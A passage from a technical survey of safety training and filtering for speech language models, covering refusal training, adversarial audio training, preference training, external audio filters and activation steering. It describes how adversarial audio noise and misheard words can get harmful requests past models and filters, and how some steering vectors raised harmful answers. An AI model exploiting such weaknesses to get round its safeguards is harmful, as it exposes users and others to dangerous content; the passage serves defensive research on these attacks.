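| Qwen2-Audio, first word | 2.6% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio, RRS | 5.9% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, original | 10.0% | 13.1% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, first word | 2.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, RRS | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

RRS raised over-refusal by 0.88 points on average, compared with 6.67 for first-word training. On Qwen-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, RRS left about as few harmful answers to spoken questions as first-word training did. On Qwen2-Audio there is a trade-off, because RRS left more than twice as many harmful answers.

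Yang and colleagues compare the methods with the same score that led them to prefer Mirror, the fall in harmful answers minus the rise in over-refusal. For Qwen2-Audio, with speech and a written instruction:

RRS: (28.11 − 5.94) − (2.06 − 1.31) = 22.17 − 0.75 = 21.42

First word: (28.11 − 2.63) − (10.11 − 1.31) = 25.48 − 8.80 = 16.68

RRS is better when the two errors are weighted equally, but first-word training is better when harmful answers are weighted more than about 2.4 times as heavily as the other error.

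The mix of real requests matters too. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and the test rates apply to all of them. First-word training would lead to about 3 harmful answers and 1,000 mistaken refusals, compared with about 6 harmful answers and 200 mistaken refusals for RRS. Many developers would accept three more harmful answers to avoid 800 mistaken refusals, but probably not if the harmful answers concerned weapons.

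The 0.88 figure is also slightly optimistic, because Yang and colleagues chose how many components of the safety vector to keep after seeing each model's test results. They kept about half the components for two models but only a quarter for Qwen2-Audio, because keeping half had raised its over-refusal to 3.9%. With the same setting for all three models, the average rise would have been about 1.5 points, still much lower than with first-word training.

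The weight penalty seems to have helped. Without it, Qwen2-Audio's over-refusal rose to 9.1% and harmful answers hardly changed. Qwen-Audio's score on a speech chat benchmark fell from 6.0 out of 10 before training to 5.4 with the penalty and 4.7 without it. Even with the penalty, its word error rate in transcription rose from 9.0% to 10.7%. The two newer models kept almost the same chat scores and transcribed slightly better than before.

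RRS needs very little data and compute. Ten passes through its 1,400 questions took about 35 minutes on two A100 GPUs. It doesn't need written refusals, but the model must be able to refuse when told to, since otherwise the safety vector has nothing to capture. When told to refuse, Qwen-Audio began its response with "I" on every harmful question, Qwen2-Audio on 87% and Qwen2.5-Omni on only 50%. RRS still worked for Qwen2.5-Omni, so the model doesn't have to follow the instruction every time.

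All three models come from one company and tend to begin refusals with the same word. Yang and colleagues expect the method to work elsewhere but haven't tested it on other model families or on anything but plain harmful questions.

### Training against deliberate noise

Somebody with a copy of a model's weights can calculate faint noise that, when added to a recording, makes the model more likely to go along with a harmful request. A listener would barely notice it. Adversarial training prepares the model for this by adding such noise to the harmful training recordings. For each recording x, the developer's software finds the noise δ that most encourages agreement, given the current weights, and then trains the model to refuse anyway:

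L_adv = −log p(refusal | x + δ)

The software has to recalculate the noise as training proceeds, because noise that works against the old weights may not work against the new ones.

Alexos and colleagues alternated this with ordinary training on 150 hours of harmless spoken questions, so that the model wouldn't forget how to help. They compared the result with plain safety tuning, which used the same four hours of harmful speech without the noise. These are the safety rates for the larger of their two models:

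| Training | Ordinary harmful questions | Strongest noise tested |
|---|---|---|
| No safety tuning | 59.1% | 12.1% |
| Plain safety tuning | 97.0% | 48.5% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71.2% |

The test had only 66 questions. On ordinary questions, plain and adversarial training differ by two questions, which could easily be chance. Under the strongest noise, they differ by 15 (47 answered safely versus 32), which is harder to attribute to chance.

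The absolute safety rates are probably too high. When Alexos and colleagues compared the automatic judge with human labels on 100 answers, the judge had caught only 65% of the unsafe ones. If it missed unsafe answers at the same rate everywhere and raised no false alarms, the 71.2% would fall to about 56% and the 48.5% to about 21%. This correction is rough, because for the untuned model it gives more unsafe answers than there were questions. But missing unsafe answers in this way wouldn't obviously favour adversarial training.

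More seriously, Alexos and colleagues report no results on harmless questions, and a model that refused everything would also have scored 100%. Their model probably doesn't do this, because they trained it on plenty of harmless speech, but a developer would have to measure over-refusal before adopting the method.

The smaller model, with a decoder of 0.8 billion parameters, remained far less safe. Under the strongest noise, its safety rate rose from 7.6% with plain tuning to 19.7% with all 150 hours of harmless training speech, and to 33.3% at best, when that speech was cut to 50 hours. The larger model did better with more harmless speech, so no single ratio was best for both models.

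Adversarial training also takes much longer. For the larger model, calculating the noise took 50 rounds per harmful recording. With 6,600 harmful and 160,000 harmless recordings, that roughly triples the total computation if a round takes about as much as a training step. The extra computation is most worthwhile for a service whose model weights are public, because an attacker can calculate the noise on a private copy and then play the result to the service. But Alexos and colleagues trained and tested against the same kind of noise, so their results don't show that the training protects against someone who rewords the request.

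### Preference training

Developers use preference data to teach text models to refuse, and the same data could also be used for speech models. *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes applying direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, to a speech model, but to make the generated speech more stable rather than to teach refusals. The evidence on refusals seems to come almost entirely from text models.

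For a harmful request x, let y⁺ be a refusal and y⁻ a harmful answer. DPO minimises

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)])

Here p₀ is the model before this training, σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, relative to the harmful answer, than it was under p₀. For a harmless twin, the developer marks the helpful answer as better than the refusal. In principle this suits the problem of over-refusal well, because the model learns from requests on both sides of the boundary between harmful and harmless.

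Some results from text models support this. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) used DPO after supervised training in Hausa. False refusals fell to 11% of harmless prompts, and the model still refused all the harmful ones. But the judges rated 94% to 95% of the refusals as low in quality, because DPO rewards choosing the better answer, not writing fluent Hausa. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) found that supervised training alone gave fluent text but small safety gains, and DPO alone gave safer but worse text. Supervised training followed by DPO gave fluent, safe answers.

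According to the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), training a text model to prefer refusals written by people made it refuse too much and lose other abilities. The developers got better results by instructing the model to refuse and using its own refusals as the preferred answers. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also argues that the preferred answers should be close to what the model would naturally write, because otherwise refusal remains a narrow and unusual behaviour. Speech developers can collect such refusals from the text decoder with little effort.

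DPO can also fail completely even when its training metrics look good. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts on a small Portuguese text model. In one, the metrics were close to perfect, but the model refused none of 16 harmful requests that it hadn't seen in training.

The formula suggests how this can happen. Suppose the original model assigns a log-probability of −40 to a refusal and −10 to a harmful answer, and training changes these to −35 and −15. The refusal has gained 10 relative to the harmful answer, so the training software counts the pair as correctly ranked. But the harmful answer is still e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as the refusal, so the model will keep giving it. For a model that initially complies with harmful requests, supervised training should come first.

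### When to stop

The training loss is therefore a poor guide to when a developer should stop training. It is better to save the model at regular intervals, test each saved version on spoken questions it hasn't trained on, and count the harmful answers and mistaken refusals.

Small question sets make these counts noisy. If ten saved versions all have a true harmful-answer rate of 3%, some will probably show 1% on 100 questions and others 5%, so the choice of the best one depends mostly on luck. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which describes multilingual safety training for text models, avoids this problem by always reporting the last version. This is fair for comparing methods, but it can leave a developer with an overtrained model. A compromise is to set acceptable error rates in advance, take the earliest version that meets them, and test it once on questions not used to choose it.

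### What developers report

Most makers of commercial speech models say little about their safety training. In *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) searched the documents of 38 speech models for terms such as "safety" and "red teaming". They marked only seven as having any safety alignment, a label that also covers filtered training data and external guardrails. The documents for eleven of the 38 reported a safety evaluation and named the languages it covered, and those for three more addressed safety without naming any languages. For Gemma 4 and Gemini 3, the evaluations they found used text and images rather than speech.

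Phi-4-Multimodal is among the best-documented models in the survey. Microsoft trained it on audio safety data and tested it with speech in eight languages, but didn't release the data. Yet it did poorly when Savoldi and colleagues tested eight models on harmful and stereotyping requests in five languages. Across all forms of input, 16% of its answers were unsafe and another 16% were controversial, meaning that their harmfulness depended on the context. When people spoke the harmful part of the request, unsafe and controversial answers together reached 44%. Qwen3-Omni, for which the survey found no documented safety alignment, gave 3% unsafe and 7% controversial answers.

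This comparison doesn't show that training on spoken refusals is useless, because Qwen3-Omni is a newer and much larger model and may have had safety training that its makers never described. But it does show that developers need to test a model even if its technical report mentions safety training. Aloufi and colleagues also report that Phi-4-Multimodal's refusal rate varied considerably between kinds of harm, and suggest that its training focused more on some kinds than others. The model also tended to give more toxic answers to spoken prompts than to written ones.

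The training of the newest Qwen model differs from the approach described so far. According to *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), the developers trained specialist models for areas such as coding, instruction following and audio understanding, then trained a single model on the specialists' outputs. They finished with reinforcement learning on text, images and audio together, in which the model tries out answers and gets higher scores for better ones. The paper does not mention refusing harmful requests when it lists the specialists or describes the scores.

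One of the scores could still matter for safety. The developers found that spoken questions remained harder for the model than written ones, and they rewarded it for responding consistently to both. If the model refuses a written request, this reward might teach it to refuse the spoken version too. That is speculation, but a developer could test it by training on matched written and spoken requests.

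### A plan and budget for a Granite-like model

Suppose a small team wants to turn a model like Granite Speech into an assistant that answers spoken questions in one pass. The model transcribes well but tends to repeat its spoken input, so the team has to train it to answer as well as to refuse. Most of the training recordings will therefore have nothing to do with safety.

The team first tests the decoder with written questions, both with and without an instruction to refuse. An instruction-tuned decoder like the one in Granite 3.3 should refuse well, so the team can use the decoder's own written answers and refusals as targets for the spoken versions of the questions. A base decoder like the one in Granite 4.1 may not refuse even when told to, in which case the team can use answers from a related instruction-tuned model of similar size. The targets are full answers in both cases, because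 the model has to learn both to answer and to refuse spoken questions.

SpeechGuard's 160,000 recordings are a reasonable example to follow for the general questions. The safety data consists of 1,200 pairs, each matching a harmful question with a similar harmless one. The pairs are split before recording into 800 for training, 100 for deciding when to stop training and 300 for the final test. Recording each training question in ten voices gives 16,000 safety recordings, half of them of harmful questions. Refusals then make up 4.5% of all training examples.

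The team should also match the harmful and harmless recordings on features unrelated to harm. *How I Aligned Your Model* includes short harmless requests because, without them, nearly all the short task requests in the safety data would have been paired with refusals. Harmful spoken questions are often short too, and a speech model could also learn to associate refusal with a voice or synthesizer that appears mainly in the harmful recordings. For the reasons *AOR-Bench* shows, some recordings should have background sound, with the same backgrounds used for harmful and harmless requests.

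| Item | Amount | How the estimate was made |
|---|---|---|
| General spoken questions | 160,000 recordings, 150 hours | The size of SpeechGuard's set |
| Safety recordings for training | 16,000 recordings, 15 hours | 800 pairs in 10 voices, 3.4 seconds each |
| Training | About 90 GPU-hours | Three passes, at half the speed of RRS |
| Checking the pairs by hand | 40 hours | 1,200 pairs, two minutes each |
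| Human recordings for the final test | 600 recordings from 15 to 20 people | 300 pairs, 30 to 40 recordings per person |
| Reading the final answers | 10 hours | 600 answers, one minute each |

The GPU estimate is based on a run by Yang and colleagues that processed 14,000 examples in 35 minutes on two A100s, or 12,000 per GPU-hour. At that speed, three passes through 176,000 recordings would take 44 GPU-hours. Training on full answers is slower than training on one hidden state. Assuming it takes twice as long, the total is 88 GPU-hours, or just under two days on two GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that costs less than $200. Even with several failed attempts, the GPUs would cost less than the staff time.

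Finding people to record the test may be the hardest part. Savoldi and colleagues gave each volunteer about 30 to 40 entries to limit their exposure to distressing material. Most volunteers said they felt more responsible for a harmful request when they spoke it aloud than when they wrote it, and 62% were uncomfortable with such recordings being released. Only half agreed to release theirs. A team that needs the recordings only for its own tests should tell volunteers that and promise not to publish the recordings.

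The team freezes the encoder and trains the projector and a LoRA adapter in the decoder. It trains the projector because the model is learning a new task from speech and may still mishear questions. After every half pass through the training data, the team tests the model on the 100 pairs set aside for this purpose. It might accept the first version that gives at most two harmful answers and refuses at most three more harmless questions than the starting model did in writing. If no version qualifies because of too many mistaken refusals, the team should add more twins or run a round of DPO. If the model gives harmful answers to questions it transcribes correctly, the team should add more refusal examples.

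The team would also benefit from a trial run that leaves out whole categories of harm. Foo and Lee sorted their test questions into 14 categories and held out four, to check that their refusal direction wasn't specific to familiar topics. The team can likewise train on ten categories and test on the other four. If the model refuses only in the categories it was trained on, the training set needs more kinds of harm, and recording the same questions in more voices won't help much. The team should then train the final version on all 14.

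The last step is to test the model once on the 300 remaining pairs, spoken by people. If it gives no harmful answers, the true rate for questions of that kind is probably below 1%. The team should also measure the word error rate, since RRS made Qwen-Audio's transcription worse. They should also test the harmful questions as text, in case the new adapter has weakened the model's refusals of written questions.

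A developer whose model already answers spoken questions can skip most of this. If the model refuses when told to, RRS on the 800 training pairs, each spoken in one voice, would take about 40 minutes on two GPUs. The developer would still need the 300 test pairs and people to record them, so testing would cost far more than training.

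## Building an external filter for speech

An external filter for speech can check a transcript of the request, the recording itself or the model's answer, which leads to four main designs:

| Design | What it can detect | What it misses | What the user waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the request and classify the text | Harmful wording | Voices, background sounds and misheard words | Speech recognition, then the classifier |
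| Classify the recording directly | Harmful wording and, with suitable training, voices and sounds | Anything its training labels didn't cover | One run of the classifier |
| Ask a general audio model to judge | In principle, anything the developer can describe in a prompt | In practice, many cues in the voice | The model's written verdict |
| Check the answer | Harmful answers, however the user worded the request | Harm that depends on who is asking | At least a sentence of the answer, then the classifier |

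### Transcribing the request and classifying the text

In this design, a speech recognizer transcribes the request, a text classifier labels the transcript, and the software passes the recording to the speech model only if the label is "safe". The developer can use any text classifier, and Granite Guardian is an obvious candidate, which IBM recommends alongside its speech models.

Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) made the first version of Granite Guardian, a safety classifier, by fine-tuning two of IBM's instruction-tuned text models. The classifier receives a filled-in template containing the user's message, a definition of one risk, such as violence, and the question of whether the message is harmful under that definition. It must answer "Yes" or "No". To check a model's response, the template includes both the user's message and the response, and the question is about the response.

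The software also calculates how confident the verdict is. It takes the 20 most likely first tokens, adds up the probabilities of those containing "yes" in any spelling to get u, and does the same for "no" to get s. The probability of risk is then

p = u / (u + s)

The developer chooses a threshold for p, and the filter blocks anything above it. Padhi and colleagues used 0.5 in their tests.

On several public test sets combined, the larger version caught 73.5% of the harmful items, and 78.1% of the items it flagged were harmful. The sizes of the test sets imply that it also flagged about 14% of the harmless items. That rate would be far too high for a voice assistant, but it is probably lower on everyday requests, because some of the harmless items came from a set designed to look alarming.

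Granite Guardian 4.1, the newest version, isn't clearly better at this task than version 3.3. Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, a page from a distributor of open models, lists safety F1 scores (a combined measure of how much harm a filter catches and how often its flags are right) of 0.79 for version 4.1 and 0.81 for version 3.3. The new version is much better at applying rules that developers write themselves. IBM warns in its documentation that developers need to test such rules, and that it trained and tested Guardian only on English. A product for Italian speakers would therefore need another classifier or a translation step.

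### How one misheard word changes the verdict

Many Americans pronounce "bomb" and "balm" alike. Suppose a user asks, "How do I make a bomb at home?", and the recognizer writes "balm". With invented probabilities, Guardian's calculation might be:

| Transcript | "Yes" tokens (u) | "No" tokens (s) | Probability of risk | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I make a bomb at home? | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 | Block |
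| How do I make a balm at home? | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | Allow |

The classifier scored the text it received correctly. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 wouldn't help, because the filter would then block many harmless requests.

A cascade would be fairly safe here, because the text model would receive the same wrong transcript and explain how to make a balm. But a speech-language model processes the recording itself, so it may recognize "bomb" correctly and answer the dangerous question after the filter has approved the harmless one. The opposite error could block someone who wants to make lip balm.

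*LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) measures how much recognition errors matter in conversation. The study started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to be unsafe, in eight categories and at five levels of severity, and a synthesizer spoke the new turn. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues, each differing from a safe one in a single turn. Five people listened to a sample and marked 97% of the unsafe dialogues as unsafe, but also 15% of the safe ones.

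Judge models then gave each dialogue a safety score from 0 to 1. Ivry and Watanabe define sensitivity as the average score of the safe dialogues minus that of the unsafe ones, at the severity level where this gap is smallest. A sensitivity of 0.457 is therefore a difference in average scores and doesn't mean that the judge detected 45.7% of the harm.

That figure is for Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, reading the exact words of the dialogues. When it read transcripts from the larger of two Whisper recognizers, its sensitivity fell to 0.282, even though the recognizer got only about 2% of the words wrong in the unsafe turns. Ivry and Watanabe suggest that most of the evidence of harm is in a few words, so a small transcription error can remove it.

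That explains the bomb example well, but it probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The smaller Whisper recognizer got over 5% of the words wrong, yet sensitivity was almost the same, at 0.288. At an error rate of 2%, about two-thirds of 20-word turns would contain no errors. Something else the two sets of transcripts share, such as missing punctuation or blurred boundaries between turns, may have contributed. A developer should therefore test the classifier on transcripts from the recognizer that the product will use, even if its error rate is low.

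### Classifying the recording directly

A classifier that takes audio directly doesn't need a separate transcript. Protect, a commercial filter from FutureAGI, is one such classifier. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) started from Gemma-3n, a small Google model that accepts text, images and audio, and trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of four risks: toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection (text that tries to override a system's instructions). Each adapter labels an input as passed or failed.

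For training data, they synthesized speech from their text examples, using about 200 reference voices and varying accent, emotion, speed and style. They mixed some recordings with noise from places like cafés and offices.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting violations, using the adapters trained to output only a label:

| Risk | Untrained Gemma-3n, audio | Protect, audio | Protect, text |
|---|---|---|---|
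| Toxicity | 58.9% | 76.7% | 82.7% |
| Sexism | 85.4% | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Privacy | 50.5% | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| Prompt injection | 86.1% | 95.0% | 96.6% |

Training helped for every risk, and detection in speech was always somewhat worse than in text. Privacy was the weakest, perhaps because names and account numbers are easy to mishear. Avinash and colleagues used a different privacy adapter, one that also explains its decisions, to compare their filter with other companies' filters on text. That adapter scored 50.9% on speech, hardly better than the untrained model. They didn't test any other companies' filters on audio.

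Protect's main advantage is speed. The median time from submitting a recording to receiving a label was 105 milliseconds, compared with 65 for text, and 99% of the audio labels arrived within 381 milliseconds. These times are for adapters that give the label before the explanation, so the software can block a request without waiting for the explanation.

Avinash and colleagues argue for using audio because a transcript loses tone of voice and background sounds. Their training data can't teach the filter to use either, because each recording has the same label as its text. If the synthesizer reads a sentence both happily and angrily, both recordings get the same label, so the filter learns to ignore the difference. This probably makes it more reliable across accents and moods, but it can't learn from this data to respond to a child's voice.

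### Asking a general audio model to judge

A developer can build a filter without training by giving a general audio model the recording and a written policy, and asking for a verdict. Changing the policy only takes a new prompt. But these models are slow because they are large and generate their verdicts one token at a time. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) timed five of them at between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds per recording.

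Audio doesn't necessarily make such a judge more sensitive. In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, the best sensitivities of the three original audio models ranged from 0.23 to 0.28, well below the 0.457 that Llama reached with exact transcripts. Adding audio to the transcript barely changed Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity, from 0.229 to 0.231. Audio Flamingo 3 did much worse with audio alone (0.154) than with a transcript (0.28), but MERaLiON, a speech model based on Google's Gemma 2, did best with audio alone.

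Audio was more useful for judging how serious the harm was. Ivry and Watanabe measured how often the judges ranked two levels of severity correctly. Adding audio to Qwen2-Audio's transcripts raised this rate from 67% to 80%. On hateful content, models that received both averaged about 71%, compared with 54% for transcripts alone.

To test whether the judges used tone of voice, the researchers reversed the recordings in 160-millisecond segments, which made the words unintelligible but kept the rhythm and loudness. Some effects of the voice on the scores remained, so the judges were responding to more than the words, but these effects were small and not always helpful.

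Rewording the prompt changed the judges' sensitivity by up to 0.4, about as much as changing the model. Sensitivity could also depend on whether the unsafe turn came first or last in the dialogue. The average difference between the two positions was 0.31 for Llama and 0.29 for Qwen2-Audio with audio and transcripts, but only 0.03 for Qwen2-Audio with transcripts alone.

Scoring each turn separately would reduce the effect of position, as Ivry and Watanabe suggest, but it could miss a harmful request that the user spreads over several turns. As a compromise, Granite Guardian can receive the whole conversation and assess only the last turn.

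Comparisons between the models need caution because the paper gives two sets of figures that don't match. Qwen2-Audio's sensitivity with audio and transcripts is 0.231 in the main results but −0.114 in a table covering six audio models. The negative figure would mean that it scored some unsafe dialogues as safer than the safe ones. Recognition errors also affected the judges differently in the later tests. They almost eliminated Gemini 2.5 Flash's small sensitivity when it had only transcripts, while Qwen2.5-Omni's sensitivity rose slightly when it had both audio and transcripts. Tests should therefore use the exact combination of model, prompt and transcript that will go into the product.

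### Separate paths for words and sound

A filter that receives only a transcript must give the same verdict whether a child or an adult asks how to use a power drill. It also has nothing to classify when a recording contains only screams or gunfire.

AudioGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in April 2026, checks sounds and words in two separate paths. SoundGuard takes the waveform. It uses a network pretrained to recognize speakers, with a small classifier on top that scores the recording for a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and harmful sounds such as gunfire, screams or someone breaking in. ContentGuard transcribes the speech with Whisper, and then TextGuard, a small fine-tuned Gemma 3 model, scores the transcript for 15 kinds of risk, such as fraud or self-harm. The two paths can run at the same time.

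The software combines the scores using rules. If sₖ is the score for sound k, c_ℓ is the score for content risk ℓ, and each τ is a threshold, then a rule applies when

sₖ ≥ τₖ for every sound in the rule, and c_ℓ ≥ τ_ℓ for every content risk in the rule

A rule might block sexual content in a child's voice, with both thresholds at 0.5. A recording that scores 0.8 for a child's voice and 0.6 for sexual content meets both conditions, so the filter blocks it. The same words from an adult might score 0.1 and 0.6, so the rule wouldn't apply. The developer orders the rules by priority, chooses whether each one allows the recording, blocks it or sends it for review, and can change them without retraining.

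The rules can only use what the two classifiers were trained to detect. TextGuard would presumably label "How do I use a drill?" as safe, so a rule that requires both a child's voice and a content risk wouldn't apply. A rule based on the child's voice alone would block everything a child asked. To handle this case, the developer would have to add a label for dangerous tools and train TextGuard on examples of it.

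Background sounds that make a request innocent raise a similar problem. SoundGuard's labels cover only harmful events, so it has none for a video game or a cooking show. A developer who wanted to allow a shouted threat during a game would first need to train SoundGuard to recognize the game.

### How AudioGuard compares with general audio models

Kang and colleagues built a benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, from the published policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. They used language models to write lines that would break those policies, and synthesizers to speak them in voices that included children's voices and cloned voices of public figures. They also collected harmful sounds without speech. They kept only examples on which three annotators agreed.

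The English part of the benchmark has 13,535 recordings. The portion that tests spoken content has 8,550, half of which are harmless but contain alarming words or sounds. The researchers also translated 1,350 examples into each of 16 other languages. They kept an unsafe recording only if standard moderation of its transcript had missed it, so the benchmark is harder for transcript filters than ordinary traffic.

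On the English speech recordings, an answer counted as correct only if both the speaker label and the content label were right. Kang and colleagues also tested the systems on two other parts of the benchmark and on four outside test sets. The last two columns give the average accuracy over all seven sets and the time per recording:

| System | Speech, voice and words | Speech, words only | Average, seven sets | Seconds |
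|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGuard | 83.2% | 93.6% | 87.1% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 35.7% | 93.4% | 74.0% | 3.2 |
| GPT-Audio | 28.9% | 84.6% | 67.2% | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 24.5% | 82.4% | 57.5% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3n | 19.4% | 80.1% | 52.4% | 0.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.5% | 52.3% | 49.9% | 1.0 |

Gemini 3 was as good as AudioGuard at classifying the words. Almost all of AudioGuard's large lead on speech comes from identifying the speaker. The general models often detected harmful content in a recording of a child but did not detect that the speaker was a child.

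That is a weakness, but the scoring probably overstates it for most products. The general models had to name the public figure whose voice they heard, while SoundGuard was trained to choose from a fixed list. A company's model may also refuse to identify people by voice, which would presumably count as an error. Recognizing public figures matters a great deal for a voice-cloning service but much less for an assistant that answers questions.

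Some of the published figures are inconsistent. On a set of recordings from attempts to misuse voice generation, AudioGuard reportedly got the sound label right 79% of the time but both labels right 89% of the time, which is impossible because getting both right includes getting the sound label right. The advantage on voices is too large for such errors to explain easily, but the exact averages are unreliable.

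The speed comparison is also not like for like. Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics card but reached Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio over the internet, so the times for those two models include network delays. Gemma 3n and Audio Flamingo 3 were faster than AudioGuard, though much less accurate.

AudioGuard also addresses recognition errors by converting some of TextGuard's training examples to speech and back into text, which trains the classifier on the kinds of mistakes a recognizer makes. This raised its accuracy on the speech recordings from 90.2% to 93.6%, removing about a third of its errors. The method needs no human recordings, so a developer could use it with almost any text classifier that can be fine-tuned.

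TextGuard's F1 score was much lower in other languages, at 0.69 in French and 0.56 in Hindi, compared with 0.86 in English. Fine-tuning it only on English had improved its performance in all 17 languages, which is encouraging for a developer with little data. But a score of 0.56 is too low for a filter to be the main protection for Hindi speakers.

### Checking the answer

The designs so far check the request. A filter can also classify the model's answer, usually together with a transcript of the request. In the bomb example, Guardian would receive a question about making a balm and an answer about explosives, and it could block the answer even though the transcript was wrong. For the same reason, an answer filter can catch requests that users have disguised or that contain noise designed to mislead the model.

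The filter can't easily catch harm that depends on who is speaking. A developer could give it a note that the speaker sounds like a child, using a detector like SoundGuard and a custom rule in Guardian, but would need to test that combination before relying on it.

The main drawback of an external filter is delay. A text assistant can hold back its answer until the filter has checked all of it. In a spoken conversation, even a one-second pause is noticeable, so voice systems start speaking before they have generated the full answer.

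### Filtering live speech

*Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026), a technical tutorial, gives typical times for a cascade. If each step waits for the one before it, speech recognition takes 400 milliseconds, writing the answer 800 and speech synthesis 400, so the user waits 1,600 milliseconds. A streaming system sends the first sentence to the synthesizer as soon as the model has written it. The model writes that sentence in about 300 milliseconds and the synthesizer produces the first sound in another 200, which cuts the total wait to 900 milliseconds.

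Suppose that a text filter takes 65 milliseconds per check, like Protect, and that AudioGuard takes its average of 1,423 milliseconds from the moment the user stops speaking. The delays would then be:

| What the system checks before it speaks | Calculation | Time to first sound |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 + 300 + 200 | 900 ms |
| The first sentence of the answer | 400 + 300 + 65 + 200 | 965 ms |
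| The whole answer | 400 + 800 + 65 + 200 | 1,465 ms |
| The request, with AudioGuard running alongside the other steps | The longer of 900 and 1,423 | 1,423 ms |

Checking the first sentence adds very little delay, and later checks may add none, because the model generates text much faster than the speech plays. At 150 words a minute, a ten-word opening sentence takes four seconds to play. In this example, the model finishes the answer 1,200 milliseconds after the user stops speaking, so the filter can check all of it before the second sentence begins, and only the first sentence reaches the user before the full check.

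At each check, the filter should examine all the text generated so far, not just the newest sentence. "Mix the two liquids" is harmless by itself but may be harmful after a sentence that names them. Longer answers need several checks, though the text usually stays well ahead of the speech.

If the filter detects harmful content after playback has begun, the system has to stop playback. Voice assistants already need a way to do this when the user interrupts. The assistant in *JarvisBench* (2026), for example, cancels playback after the user has spoken for 0.8 seconds. A filter could trigger the same mechanism, but the user would already have heard part of the answer.

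Some filters check every token instead of every sentence. To measure whether such a filter can keep up, *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time the filter takes to make one decision by the time the model takes to write one token. If the result is below 1, the decision arrives before the next token. A filter that takes 65 milliseconds per decision would be too slow for a model that writes a token every 20 milliseconds, since the ratio is 3.25. It could still check each 15-token sentence, which takes the model 300 milliseconds to write. Token-level checks therefore matter mostly for text shown on a screen as the model writes it, because a speech system can usually wait for a complete sentence.

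These calculations assume that the system has the text of the answer before it plays the audio. A model that generates speech directly may not provide that text. If it doesn't, the filter has to transcribe the output and can make the same errors as with the input. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) warns that even when the text is available, it is an imperfect record of what the system played.

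### What vendors document about their filters

IBM's documentation suggests using the main Guardian models for monitoring and spot checks, where moderate delays are acceptable, and a much smaller 38-million-parameter model for stricter time limits. The smaller model recognizes only hate, abuse and profanity, so it would probably let through a politely worded request for bomb-making instructions. A developer building a live assistant therefore can't treat the recommendation to use Guardian with IBM's speech models as a complete solution, and has to measure the delay on the product's own hardware.

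FutureAGI documents Protect's speed in more detail, but its figures come from synthetic speech and its own tests. It doesn't report how often the audio filter fails on live conversations in which people interrupt each other.

Some evidence suggests that voice-generation services' own safeguards let harmful material through. Kang and colleagues kept only the unsafe recordings that the services did not block. They don't report how many attempts were blocked, so the failure rate is unknown. A developer who plans to rely on a provider's built-in filter can measure this rate with the same kind of test set used for the model.

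## Intervening inside the model without retraining it

The four recent methods below fall between external filters and safety fine-tuning. They read the decoder's hidden states while it processes a request and change them so that the model refuses harmful requests more often. Two of them also train added weights, so "without retraining" is only partly accurate. All four need access to the model's internals, so they can't protect a model available only through an API.

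### Adding a refusal vector

The simplest method, activation steering, adds a fixed vector v to the hidden state h at every token the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. In text models, v is usually an average difference between two groups of requests, such as the refusal direction described earlier. Lin and colleagues calculated such vectors from spoken requests and found that they made the models more dangerous. They then developed their own version, SARSteer. These are the harmful-answer rates on 250 spoken questions, with a written instruction asking for detailed steps:

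| Vector added | Qwen2-Audio | Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 15.6% |
| From harmful requests towards harmless ones | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| From answered requests towards refused ones | 90.8% | 30.7% |
| SARSteer | 10.8% | 10.0% |

Lin and colleagues argue that because the models separate harmful and harmless speech early, there is no shared region where steering from one group to the other makes sense. They conclude that effective steering has to come from text.

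That conclusion is too strong. The first vector moves a harmful request towards the harmless ones, which the model answers, so we would expect more harmful answers in any medium. Foo and Lee similarly weakened refusals by removing the opposite vector. The second vector is a fairer test because it points towards refusal, and it failed badly on Qwen2-Audio. But in Qwen2.5-Omni, the harmful-minus-harmless directions from speech and text were almost identical, so the failure may be specific to some models or to how the researchers chose the groups.

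SARSteer avoids the problem by keeping the recording the same and changing only the text beside it. The software runs each of 100 harmful recordings a through the model twice, once with the usual written instruction t and once with the sentence p, "I cannot assist with that", added to it. The steering vector is the average difference:

v = mean of h(a, t + p) − mean of h(a, t)

Both runs contain the same audio, so most of what is specific to the recording should cancel out, leaving the effect of the refusal sentence.

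On its own, this vector also makes the model refuse harmless requests. To limit that, Lin and colleagues collect the hidden states of 100 harmless recordings and use principal component analysis to find the directions in which these states vary most. They put the top ten directions into a matrix U and remove them from the vector:

v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

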